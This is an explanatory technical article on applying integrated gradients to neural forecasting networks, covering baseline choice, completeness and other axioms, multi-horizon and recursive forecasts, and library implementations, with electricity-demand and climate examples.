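# Integrated gradients for time-series forecasts: baselines, integration steps, approximation error and averaging

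## What does it mean to attribute a forecast to past values?

Integrated gradients explains a neural network's output by comparing it with the output for a chosen reference input, the baseline, and dividing the difference among the individual input values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks for images, text and chemistry. Researchers later applied it to forecasting. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) mention hydrologists who used it to find how much rain, temperature and radiation contributed to a river's modelled discharge, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) applies it to hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian regions.

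In a forecasting network most of the input values are past observations. The result is then a statement of this kind: of the 600 megawatts by which this forecast exceeds the reference forecast, 250 go to the demand one hour ago and 40 to the temperature at noon. (Forecasters also use "baseline" for a simple competing model, which is a different thing.)

### The input window and the forecast

A forecasting network is a function from a table of past values to one or more future values. Suppose a grid operator wants to forecast electricity demand for each of the next 24 hours, and gives the network the demand and temperature for each of the last 24. This table, called the input window, has 24 rows and 2 columns, or 48 numbers. Each row is a lag and each column is a feature. Lag 1 is the most recent hour, and lag 24 is one day before the first forecast hour. In general there are L lags and D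 features. The horizon is the number of steps ahead being forecast, here from 1 to 24 hours.

*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the hourly load of the grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which peaks at roughly 14 gigawatts. Its models use windows far longer than 24 hours, as well as the weather for the hours to come. A window can also cover many variables. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasters that take 24 hours of 14 weather variables as input, so the credit for a forecast may be divided among 336 values.

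Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that most explanation methods need a single differentiable quantity, which may be one element of the forecast or a sum or mean of several. This quantity is called the target output and written F(X), where X is the input window. A 24-hour forecast has 24 hourly target outputs, each with its own table of 48 attributions. The operator could also explain the day's total, but this may hide differences between hours.

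Before any of this, most practitioners standardise the data by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The forecasting tutorial for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, computes both figures on the training data alone, so that nothing about the test period leaks into the model. If demand averages 7 gigawatts with a standard deviation of 1.5, a reading of 8.5 becomes 1 and a reading of 7 becomes 0. Zero now means average demand rather than no demand, which matters because several explanation methods treat zero as a special value. An input window of 48 zeros means that demand and temperature both stayed exactly at their long-run averages for 24 hours, which has probably never happened.

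### Sensitivity and attribution

The gradient of the target output is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is a sensitivity: how fast the forecast rises or falls as that input alone changes by a very small amount. For example, the slope for the temperature three hours ago shows how the forecast would change if that temperature had been slightly higher. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 48 slopes in one backward pass.

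Attribution answers something else, namely how much of a given difference in the forecast belongs to each input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a small example. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second one. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so anyone with a spare dollar should put it in the second. But if the person has in fact put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the final capital of $115,000 consists of $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. The ranking has turned round. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, a slip.)

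The same reversal happens with demand and temperature. Suppose the forecast is approximately linear near today's window, rising by 0.9 gigawatts for each standard deviation of demand at lag 1 and falling by 0.2 gigawatts for each standard deviation of temperature at lag 1. The forecast is more sensitive to demand. But on a cold evening, when demand is 0.1 standard deviations above average and temperature is 3 standard deviations below, the attributions relative to average conditions are 0.09 gigawatts for demand and 0.6 gigawatts for temperature.

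For linear models, Letzgus and colleagues give the contribution of an input as w · (x − x̃), its weight times its distance from a reference value. This contribution depends on the window of past values, while a sensitivity analysis uses only w and so gives the same result for every window.

For a network, the obvious substitute for the weight is the gradient at the actual window. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives Input×Gradient, which *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input were set to zero. The attribution to input i is xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, and the sum of these products approximates F(X) − F(0). The method therefore implicitly uses a window of zeros as its reference.

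On the cold evening, demand at lag 1 was 7.15 gigawatts and the slope was 0.6 gigawatts per gigawatt, so Input×Gradient credits that hour with 4.29 gigawatts. In standardised units, the input is 0.1, the slope is 0.9, and the credit is 0.09. The network and the window are the same in both calculations, but zero means no demand in the first and average demand in the second. If both calculations had measured the input from the same reference demand, the change of units would have cancelled out. Because standardisation sets average demand to zero, an hour of exactly average demand always receives no credit, however much the forecast may depend on it.

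How much sensitivity and attribution differ in a nonlinear forecaster has to be measured, and Higgs and colleagues have done so in one case. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, the standard three-equation example of chaos, and scored the influence of each of three inputs on each of three outputs at 500 points. The correlation between the sensitivities and the scores from Input×Gradient and its close relatives lay between −0.08 and 0.02, and rose to at most 0.35 when absolute values were compared. The gradient was therefore nearly useless as a guide to the contributions on this network. However, a chaotic system with three inputs is very different from electricity demand, and a forecaster with a nearly linear response would behave differently.

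### Where the gradient goes flat

Input×Gradient has a hidden reference, but a worse problem is that it uses the slope at only one point. That slope can be zero even when the input accounts for the whole change in the forecast.

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which return their argument if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sundararajan and colleagues build a counterexample from a single ReLU, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The unit is active below x = 1, where f(x) = x, and off above x = 1, where f stays at 1.

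| x | f(x) | gradient | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2. Since x is the only input, the whole rise must be attributed to it, but both the gradient and Input×Gradient are zero at x = 2. This problem is called saturation. In a forecast, x could be the number of degrees above a mild day's temperature and f the extra demand for cooling, which stops growing once every air conditioner is running. On a very hot day, one more degree doesn't change the forecast, so a gradient of zero is the correct sensitivity, but it doesn't mean that heat contributed nothing to the forecast.

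Switching inputs off one at a time can miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network that saturates in the sum of two inputs, in effect 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Neighbouring lags of an hourly series carry much the same information, so a forecasting model could easily saturate in a similar way.

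Input×Gradient can also give an input too much credit. A single unit max(0, x − 10) outputs almost nothing when x is just above 10, but its gradient there is already 1, so Input×Gradient credits x with slightly more than 10. Recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and are common in forecasting, also saturate. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues noted in 2016 that the gates controlling what such a network keeps in memory are nearly flat when fully open or fully shut.

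A linear forecaster has the same slope everywhere, so multiplying each past value's slope by its distance from the baseline gives its exact contribution to the change in the forecast. DLinear, a popular model that adds a linear forecast of the trend to a linear forecast of the remainder, is one example. In a nonlinear forecaster, the slope changes with the input, so a single slope is not enough. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual window, so the attribution depends on both endpoints.

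### As opposed to what?

People who explain classifiers can often leave the choice of baseline in the background. When a network labels an image "cat", the task is to explain why it chose that label over another, so the other classes provide the comparison. The explanation measures distance from the threshold at which the label would have changed. The baseline still matters, but according to Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, a single neutral one should suffice.

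A forecast has no such threshold, so someone has to choose a baseline to compare it with. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature, with the climate's internal fluctuations filtered out, from a map of one year's surface temperatures in a climate simulation. For a map of the year 2022, it returned 15.4 °C. With a baseline of 0 °C, there are 15.4 degrees to divide among the regions of the map. With the late nineteenth-century mean of 14.1 °C as the baseline, there are only 1.3, and different regions contribute the most. Mamalakis and colleagues call attribution without a baseline an ill-defined task and stress that the problem is not specific to neural networks. Even in a linear model without a constant term, saying that input i contributes wᵢxᵢ is correct only if the implicit baseline is zero.

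Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to show that attribution depends on the reference value. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Compared with a price of zero, they reckon, both bidders deserve roughly half the credit. But if the bids and price were the same and the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, only the extra 100 would need explaining, and the second bidder, who bid below that reserve, had no part in it.

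Some applications supply their own baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that run the same model twice, for stress tests and loan-loss accounting, and must explain why the second forecast differs from the first. The earlier run is the baseline. The grid operator usually has to choose one. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because people assign blame by imagining the cause absent, and they suggest a black image as the baseline for images. Absence is harder to define for the grid operator's inputs, because it is hard to say what an absent temperature would be and a day with zero demand would be a blackout.

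An advantage of regression over most classification is that the attributions come in the units of the forecast. An operator can compare 0.6 gigawatts with the capacity of a power station, whereas a share of a class score means little to most people. If the network forecasts in standardised units, multiplying the attributions by the standard deviation of demand converts them to gigawatts. For this reason, Letzgus and colleagues prefer methods whose attributions add up to the quantity they explain.

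The quantity being attributed is the forecast, not its accuracy. Some methods attribute the error instead. For instance, the scores of Zhao and colleagues divide a change in squared error among the cells of the window. Computing them requires knowing what actually happened, and a positive score means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. When integrated gradients is applied to the forecast itself, a positive score means only that the cell raised the forecast relative to the baseline forecast.

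### One forecast or many

Everything so far concerns a single window and a single target output. This is a local explanation. A global explanation describes the forecaster's behaviour over a whole data set, and the usual way to get one is to compute many local explanations and average them, often after dropping the signs. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words differently: their "local attribution" is a sensitivity and their "global attribution" a contribution, both for one input.)

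The two kinds of explanation can give very different impressions of the same model. Hertel and colleagues explained a year of daily forecasts from two large pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. They used SHAP, which scores an input by the average change in the forecast when that input is added to various subsets of the others. Over the year, past load accounted for 89% of the total absolute attribution for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS, while temperature accounted for less than 4% for either model. A reader of these totals might well decide not to pay for weather data.

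Temperature, sunshine and holidays together account for about 11% of the attribution in Chronos-2, but giving the model these three inputs reduced its mean absolute error by 27%, from 214 to 156 megawatts. They matter on particular days, chiefly when conditions differ from the day before, and for much of the year they add little to what the past load already contains. When the weather turned milder on 20 and 21 February, the temperature input lowered the forecast, as one would expect where people heat with electricity. The holiday indicator lowered the forecast on 1 May and raised it again on 2 May.

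## How are integrated gradients defined for a forecasting network?

Let xᵢⱼ be the value of feature j at lag i in the input window X, and x′ᵢⱼ the corresponding value in the baseline X′. For a target output F, the attribution to that one cell is

Aᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(X′ + α(X − X′))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the formula with a single index for the inputs. The formula here has two only because the window has rows and columns.

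Each value of α from 0 to 1 gives a window on the straight line from the baseline to the actual window. If the baseline is average conditions and the actual temperature at lag 1 is 3 standard deviations below average, then at α = 0.5 that temperature is 1.5 standard deviations below average, and the other 47 cells in the grid operator's window are also halfway between their baseline and actual values. The partial derivative is the slope of the forecast with respect to one cell at that intermediate window. Since α covers a range of length 1, integrating the slope over α gives its average along the line.

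The factor in front is the difference between the cell's actual value and its baseline value. A cell that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, as an hour of average demand did under Input×Gradient. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the reference page of a library for explaining PyTorch networks, documents an option to leave this factor out, which gives an average sensitivity rather than an attribution.

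Averaging the gradient along the path solves the saturation problem of the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole rise in the output.

### Two lags by hand

Suppose a forecaster uses only two lags and computes f = 10 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂. The actual window is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the path consists of the windows (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ is 2 + x₂ and the slope for x₂ is x₁.

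| α | window | slope for x₁ | slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 5 | 2 |

Both slopes rise linearly, so their averages are the values at the midpoint, 3.5 and 1. The attributions are 2 × 3.5 = 7 for lag 1 and 3 × 1 = 3 for lag 2. They sum to 10, which equals the forecast's increase from 10 at the baseline to 20 at the actual window. Input×Gradient uses only the slopes in the last row and returns 10 and 6. Their sum is 16, which is 6 too high because the method counts the product x₁x₂ twice.

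Of the 7 units for lag 1, 4 come from the term 2x₁ and 3 from the product, whose value of 6 the method splits equally between the lags. When the baseline is zero, each input's share of a product is proportional to its exponent, a general rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. For x₁²x₂, the shares would be two thirds and one third. The forecaster itself does not determine this split. Lag 2 has no effect when lag 1 is zero, and one could argue for giving it less, or more. The constant 10 goes to neither lag because it is already in the baseline forecast. A different baseline would change both attributions and their sum.

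### Why the attributions add up

The sum came out right because of completeness, which holds for any number of lags and features. The proof follows the forecast along the path as a function of α alone:

g(α) = F(X′ + α(X − X′))

As α increases, cell (i, j) moves at the constant rate xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ. By the chain rule, the rate at which the forecast changes is the sum over all cells of this rate times the cell's slope:

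g′(α) = Σᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∂F(X′ + α(X − X′))/∂xᵢⱼ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(X) − F(X′).

Both steps need some smoothness. Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be continuous everywhere, with partial derivatives that are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, and note that networks of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling layers qualify. Continuity matters because integrating the gradient misses any jumps in the output. A forecaster that rounds its output to the nearest 100 megawatts has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its attributions would all be zero even when its forecast differed from the baseline forecast. Forecasters built from decision trees have the same problem because their output is piecewise constant.

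The second half of the condition is slightly too weak. A straight line in a 48-dimensional space has measure zero, so the whole path can lie where the slope does not exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two values are equal all along the path, and the maximum has a kink wherever they are equal, so integrated gradients is undefined. A forecaster that takes the maximum over neighbouring lags could meet this case when the series is flat. Software still returns numbers, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum. Under the usual convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at zero, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁.

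### The other axioms, and a uniqueness claim that failed

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they found no experiment that could tell a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving network. Besides completeness, they list these:

- Sensitivity: if the baseline and the input differ in one value and the outputs differ, that value gets a non-zero attribution. Completeness implies this. A companion axiom, also called dummy, gives zero to any input on which the function does not depend.
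- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their architecture.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: two inputs that can swap places without changing the function get equal attributions when their values are equal in both the window and the baseline.

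Linearity is the most useful of these properties in forecasting. If an operator averages the forecasts of five networks, the attributions for the average forecast are the averages of the five networks' attributions, provided all five use the same baseline.

Other methods also satisfy most of the list. Any path from the baseline to the actual window, even a bent one, yields complete attributions. In the two-lag example, raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives attributions of 4 and 6, while raising x₂ first gives 10 and 0. The 2017 paper made two claims to single out the straight line. Drawing on the economics of sharing a project's cost among its users, it claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

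Both claims were wrong as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that the first does not carry over from economics, because the cost of a project does not fall when a user demands more, whereas a demand forecast can fall when the temperature rises. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values to their actual ones. With this axiom, the only methods left are path methods and weighted averages of them.

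Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021). The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and a bent path in all others. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the original theorem and adds that other paths may preserve symmetry for a particular function.

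Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires that shifting or rescaling an input, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. This forces the path to have the same shape for every window. Among paths on which each input moves in only one direction, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. For a forecaster, the axiom means that standardising demand does not affect the attributions as long as the baseline represents the same level of demand before and after. The axiom does not cover taking logarithms, because a straight line in the logarithm of demand is a curve in demand. Using demand or its logarithm as the input can therefore give different attributions for the same forecast.

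*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety group Apollo Research on attributing activity between a network's hidden layers, derives the straight-line path from a different requirement. If the coordinates are rotated so that a single axis points from the baseline to the actual input, that axis must receive all the credit. This requirement is reasonable for hidden layers, which have no natural coordinates, but less compelling for a forecasting network, whose lags and features are the coordinates people want explained. A commenter on the post rejects completeness and doubts that any sensible method can have it. Another reply argues that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised. That defence is stronger for forecasts, because an operator who adds up gigawatts needs a meaningful total. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar point about models that estimate insurance premiums.

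The corrected theorems show which assumptions lead to integrated gradients, and anyone who rejects one of them can reasonably prefer another method, such as SHAP. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. SHAP averages over both orders of adding the inputs and attributes one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

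### Back through the sequence

Nothing in the formula refers to time. A forecaster that reads its window all at once, as DLinear does, is an ordinary function of 48 numbers. A recurrent network starts from the oldest lag and carries a summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If hᵢ is the state after reading lag i, the slope for that lag is a product:

∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂h₁ × ∂h₁/∂h₂ × … × ∂hᵢ₋₁/∂hᵢ × ∂hᵢ/∂xᵢ

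The gradient passes back through every step between the forecast and the lag. If each step halves the influence of the state before it, the slope for lag 24 is 0.5²³ times the slope for lag 1, or about one eight-millionth of it. So a tiny attribution to yesterday's demand may correctly describe a network in which the influence of earlier inputs fades quickly.

A zero attribution may also come from an error in the code. To save memory, programmers often train recurrent networks with a backward pass that stops after a fixed number of steps. If that limit is still in place when someone computes attributions, every lag beyond it gets zero, even though the forecast depends on those lags.

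Many forecasting networks also use attention, which computes weights for the different lags. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against treating these weights as an explanation, because in a recurrent network with attention, an input also affects the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. The gradient includes these routes, which attention weights leave out.

### One table for each horizon

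Explaining the grid operator's 24 target outputs, one for each hour, takes 1,152 attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues faced the same situation in machine translation and attributed each output token (a word or piece of a word) separately to the words of the input sentence.

Captum requires the index of the output to be explained. In *How do we interpret a multivariate forecasting model with Captum?*, a question on the PyTorch forum, a user had left out the index and got an error because the library cannot take a gradient with respect to multiple outputs. Adding up the outputs avoids the error, but the attributions then explain the day's total. If last night's temperature raises the forecast for 8:00 by 0.3 gigawatts and lowers the forecast for 20:00 by 0.3, its attribution in the total is zero. Alibi, an explanation library from Seldon, accepts any function that turns the predictions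 into a single number, which makes the choice explicit. By linearity, the table for the total is the sum of the 24 hourly tables, but the hourly tables cannot be recovered from the total.

A separate table for each output is useful because the important lags can change with the horizon. Unit8's *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for the forecasting library Darts, compares forecasts of electricity consumption 12 and 24 hours ahead and finds that the ranking of the lags changes, though it uses SHAP rather than integrated gradients. The toolkit tslens, released in August 2026, returns a separate table of lags by features for every output.

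### Forecasts made from earlier forecasts

Some networks forecast only one step ahead. They forecast the second hour by adding their first forecast to the input window as if it were an observation, and they repeat this for later hours. The attribution for the second hour then depends on whether the gradient flows through the first forecast.

For example, a linear forecaster might predict ŷ₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ and then apply the same weights to ŷ₁ and x₁ to predict ŷ₂ = 0.5ŷ₁ + 0.3x₁. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the forecasts are ŷ₁ = 1.3 and ŷ₂ = 1.25. With a baseline of zeros, there are three ways to explain ŷ₂.

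| Treatment of ŷ₁ | x₁ | x₂ | ŷ₁ | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flows through it | 1.10 | 0.15 | none | 1.25 |
| It counts as an input | 0.60 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Gradient stops and it gets no share | 0.60 | 0 | none | 0.60 |

Letting the gradient flow divides the forecast among actual observations, which is what the grid operator normally wants. Counting ŷ₁ as an input explains how the network made its last step, and can show that a forecast for tomorrow evening depends mostly on the network's own earlier output. The third treatment is a mistake because it leaves more than half of the forecast unattributed. This mistake is easy to make because forecasting code often switches gradients off while generating the forecast.

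Some recursive forecasters feed back a random draw from a predicted distribution instead of a single best guess. F can then take different values for the same window, so computing the attributions requires using the same random numbers at every point on the path.

### Which number from a distribution?

A probabilistic forecaster outputs a distribution for each hour, so the target output could be the distribution's mean, median, another quantile or one of its parameters. Suppose the network returns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The 90th percentile is about μ + 1.28σ. Integrated gradients are linear in the output, so the percentile's attributions are those of μ plus 1.28 times those of σ. If the cold evening's temperature adds 0.6 gigawatts to the mean and 0.1 gigawatts to the standard deviation, it adds about 0.73 gigawatts to the 90th percentile.

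An input can also affect the spread of a forecast without changing its mean. An explanation of the mean would assign that input zero attribution, even though it may be why the operator keeps an extra power station in reserve. Explaining the spread requires a separate target output, such as σ or the difference between an upper and a lower quantile.

### Categories, known future inputs and units

The day of the week often enters a network as an integer from 0 to 6, which the network uses to look up a learned list of numbers, the embedding. The forecast has no gradient with respect to the integer, and a point halfway between Monday and Thursday has no embedding. The path must therefore run between embeddings, and the day's attribution is the sum of the attributions to the numbers in its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for words.

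Many forecasting networks also take inputs other than lags, such as known future inputs (tomorrow's weather forecast and calendar position) and static features (the region a series belongs to). By completeness, the attributions to all inputs that move along the path add up to the difference between the actual and baseline forecasts, so if these other inputs move too, the attributions to past values alone will not add up to it. These other inputs can instead be held at their actual values. Captum accepts such fixed inputs through a separate argument and computes no attributions for them. Holding them fixed changes the explanation, because the baseline forecast is now for average past demand combined with tomorrow's actual weather. It can also change the attributions to the inputs that still move. In the two-lag example, holding x₂ at 3 would raise the attribution to x₁ from 7 to 10.

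Attributions in standardised units are converted to gigawatts by multiplying them by the standard deviation of demand. The baseline forecast is converted the same way, but the mean must also be added back. If the network forecasts the logarithm of demand, no such multiplication works, so F must include the exponential that converts the forecast to gigawatts, and the gradient must be taken through it.

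### What a forecasting library does

NeuralForecast, an open-source library with more than 30 forecasting networks, makes most of these choices for its users and uses Captum for the calculation. *Explainability for Deep Learning Forecasting Models*, a tutorial from Nixtla, the company behind the library, explains forecasts of monthly passenger numbers for two airlines. The network, NHITS, reads 24 months of data and forecasts the next 12. The tutorial trains it for only 20 optimisation steps, so its attributions demonstrate the software but reveal little about air travel.

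Each forecast has 109 attributions: 24 for past passenger numbers, 24 for flags that mark whether each past value is available, 24 for the passenger number a year before each month, 36 for a trend variable that extends through the forecast period, and 1 for a static label of the airline. With two airlines and 12 horizons, there are 24 such sets. Some inputs overlap. For example, the passenger number from 13 months back enters both as a past value and as the year-earlier figure for the most recent month. Its attribution is split between these two inputs, and their sum measures how much that month mattered.

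For the first airline and the first month ahead, the forecast is 412.8 and the baseline forecast is 396.1, so the method divides a difference of 16.7 among the inputs. The baseline is a window of zeros by default. The two forecasts are close, which suggests that these are zeros after scaling and stand for typical recent values rather than months without passengers. The tutorial's chart labels the baseline forecast E[f(X)], the usual symbol for an average prediction, because it borrows its plotting code from the SHAP package. Here the value is the forecast for a single window, the baseline. The plotting code also numbers the past values in the order the library stores them. Libraries usually store the oldest value first, in which case the bar labelled "y_lag1" belongs to the value 24 months back.

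The library explains every horizon separately unless the user selects some of them. For networks trained to predict quantiles, it explains the median by default and the lower and upper bounds on request. It cannot yet explain networks that output the parameters of a normal or Student's t distribution. Recurrent networks in NeuralForecast can forecast recursively or all at once, according to release notes collected by ecosyste.ms, but integrated gradients is available only for the second kind. A user who wants to explain a recursive forecast with it has to write the code and decide where the gradient flows. When one network forecasts several series together, the output gains a dimension, so that one airline's past can receive credit for the other's forecast. (The tutorial's introduction still says that such networks are unsupported, although a later part explains one.)

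Users are most likely to overlook the choice of scaling. NeuralForecast can scale each window inside the network and then convert the attributions back to the original units, here passengers. It can also scale each whole series before training, but then the attributions stay in scaled units and no longer add up to the forecast, and the library issues a warning. Nixtla advises that the relative scores remain valid and comparable, but this holds only within one series. A score of 0.5 represents 750 megawatts in a region whose demand has a standard deviation of 1.5 gigawatts, but 50 megawatts in a region where the standard deviation is 0.1 gigawatts.

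## Which baseline should the forecast be compared with?

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see in a linear forecaster, where a cell with weight w and reading x gets the attribution w · (x − x′). Raising the baseline value x′ by one unit lowers this attribution by w in every window. If an operator subtracts a cell's attribution on Monday from its attribution on Tuesday, the baseline cancels, leaving w times the difference between the two readings.

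In a nonlinear forecaster, moving the baseline also changes the average slopes, because the path runs through different windows. For the earlier two-lag forecaster f = 10 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂ and actual window (2, 3), the path from a baseline of (1, 1) consists of the windows (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The average slopes are 4 and 1.5 and the inputs change by 1 and 2, so the attributions are 4 and 3, compared with 7 and 3 from the baseline (0, 0). Lag 2's attribution happens to stay the same because its input changes by 2 instead of 3 while its average slope rises from 1 to 1.5.

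| Baseline | Baseline forecast | Difference to explain | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 13 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 18 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 34 | −14 | −11 | −3 |

Every row uses the same forecaster and window, but lag 1 accounts for most of the difference in the first row and none of it in the third. Completeness holds in all four rows, so it cannot be used to choose between the baselines.

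### One temperature map, four baselines

The climate network of Mamalakis and colleagues shows the same effect. Its data came from 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model, which share the same greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions but differ in their natural fluctuations. Each input was one simulation's temperature map for one year, with 10,512 grid points, and the target was that year's temperature averaged over the globe and over all the simulations. Averaging over simulations removes fluctuations such as El Niño, so the network had to recognise the warming common to all of them and ignore the rest. (This is regression but not forecasting, since the map and the target belong to the same year.)

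The network was small, with two hidden layers of eight and five ReLUs. After training on 70 simulations, it had a mean absolute error of 0.068 °C on the other 10. Mamalakis and colleagues explained its estimate of 15.4 °C for 2022 using four baselines.

| Baseline map | Output | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 | the belt from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
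| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The first explanation is, in effect, that the Earth is warmer than freezing because the tropics are warm. That is true in any year, so we learn nothing from it about global warming. The Himalayas contribute little in this explanation, but they are among the largest contributors when the baseline is the late nineteenth century. The polar regions contribute almost nothing with that baseline, even though they warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much for the network to use them as a sign of the common trend.

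The comparison with 2025 tests whether the network relies on El Niño. The simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, so the two maps differ sharply there, but the region received hardly any attribution. The network had apparently learned to ignore El Niño, as it should. A user who suspects that a forecaster relies on some input can likewise pick a baseline that differs from the actual window in that input.

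Mamalakis and colleagues repeated all four explanations with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and got almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same. They attributed this to the simple network and the nearly linear task. In a nearly linear network the slopes barely change, so maps for different baselines differ mainly because each region's distance from the baseline differs. With a more nonlinear forecaster, the slopes would change too, as in the two-lag example. Results from two explanation methods may therefore differ only because the methods use different baselines.

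### Does the baseline forecast have to be near zero?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline whose output is near zero and which conveys "a complete absence of signal". When the baseline's output is near zero, the attributions add up to roughly the model's output for the input being explained, so readers can interpret them without considering the baseline. The second requirement rules out inputs that have been altered to produce a near-zero output. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions measured from that photograph would be partly due to the alteration. For object recognition, a black image meets both requirements.

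"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defines integrated gradients for a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as a classifier. It recommends a baseline that is uninformative and scores near zero. If a classifier has 1,000 classes, an uninformative image scores about 0.001 for each class, so it meets both requirements. With two classes, an uninformative input scores 0.5, so it doesn't meet the second.

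For a forecast in gigawatts, whether a baseline passes the near-zero rule depends on where the units place zero. Adding a constant to every forecast changes no gradient and therefore no attribution, but it can change the result of the rule. Of the four climate baselines, only the map of zeros has an output near 0 °C. In kelvins the same output is about 273, and the map fails. It is also the least realistic of the four, since no such map occurred in the training or test data. To satisfy the rule, the grid operator would have to search for a window where the network forecasts no demand. That window would probably be the kind of contrived input that the second requirement is meant to exclude.

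Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, found this problem with DETR, a network that finds objects in images and returns the coordinates of a box around each one. Given a black image, DETR still returns boxes whose coordinates are not near zero. Cui and Fan conclude that users should choose the baseline from the inputs alone and use the network's output for it as the reference, whatever that output is. They call the near-zero rule incorrect, which is a little harsh, since it makes a classifier's attributions easier to read. But their replacement suits forecasts much better. Users still face the harder choice of which input to use, because Cui and Fan allow any reasonable input as the baseline, depending on what the user wants to know.

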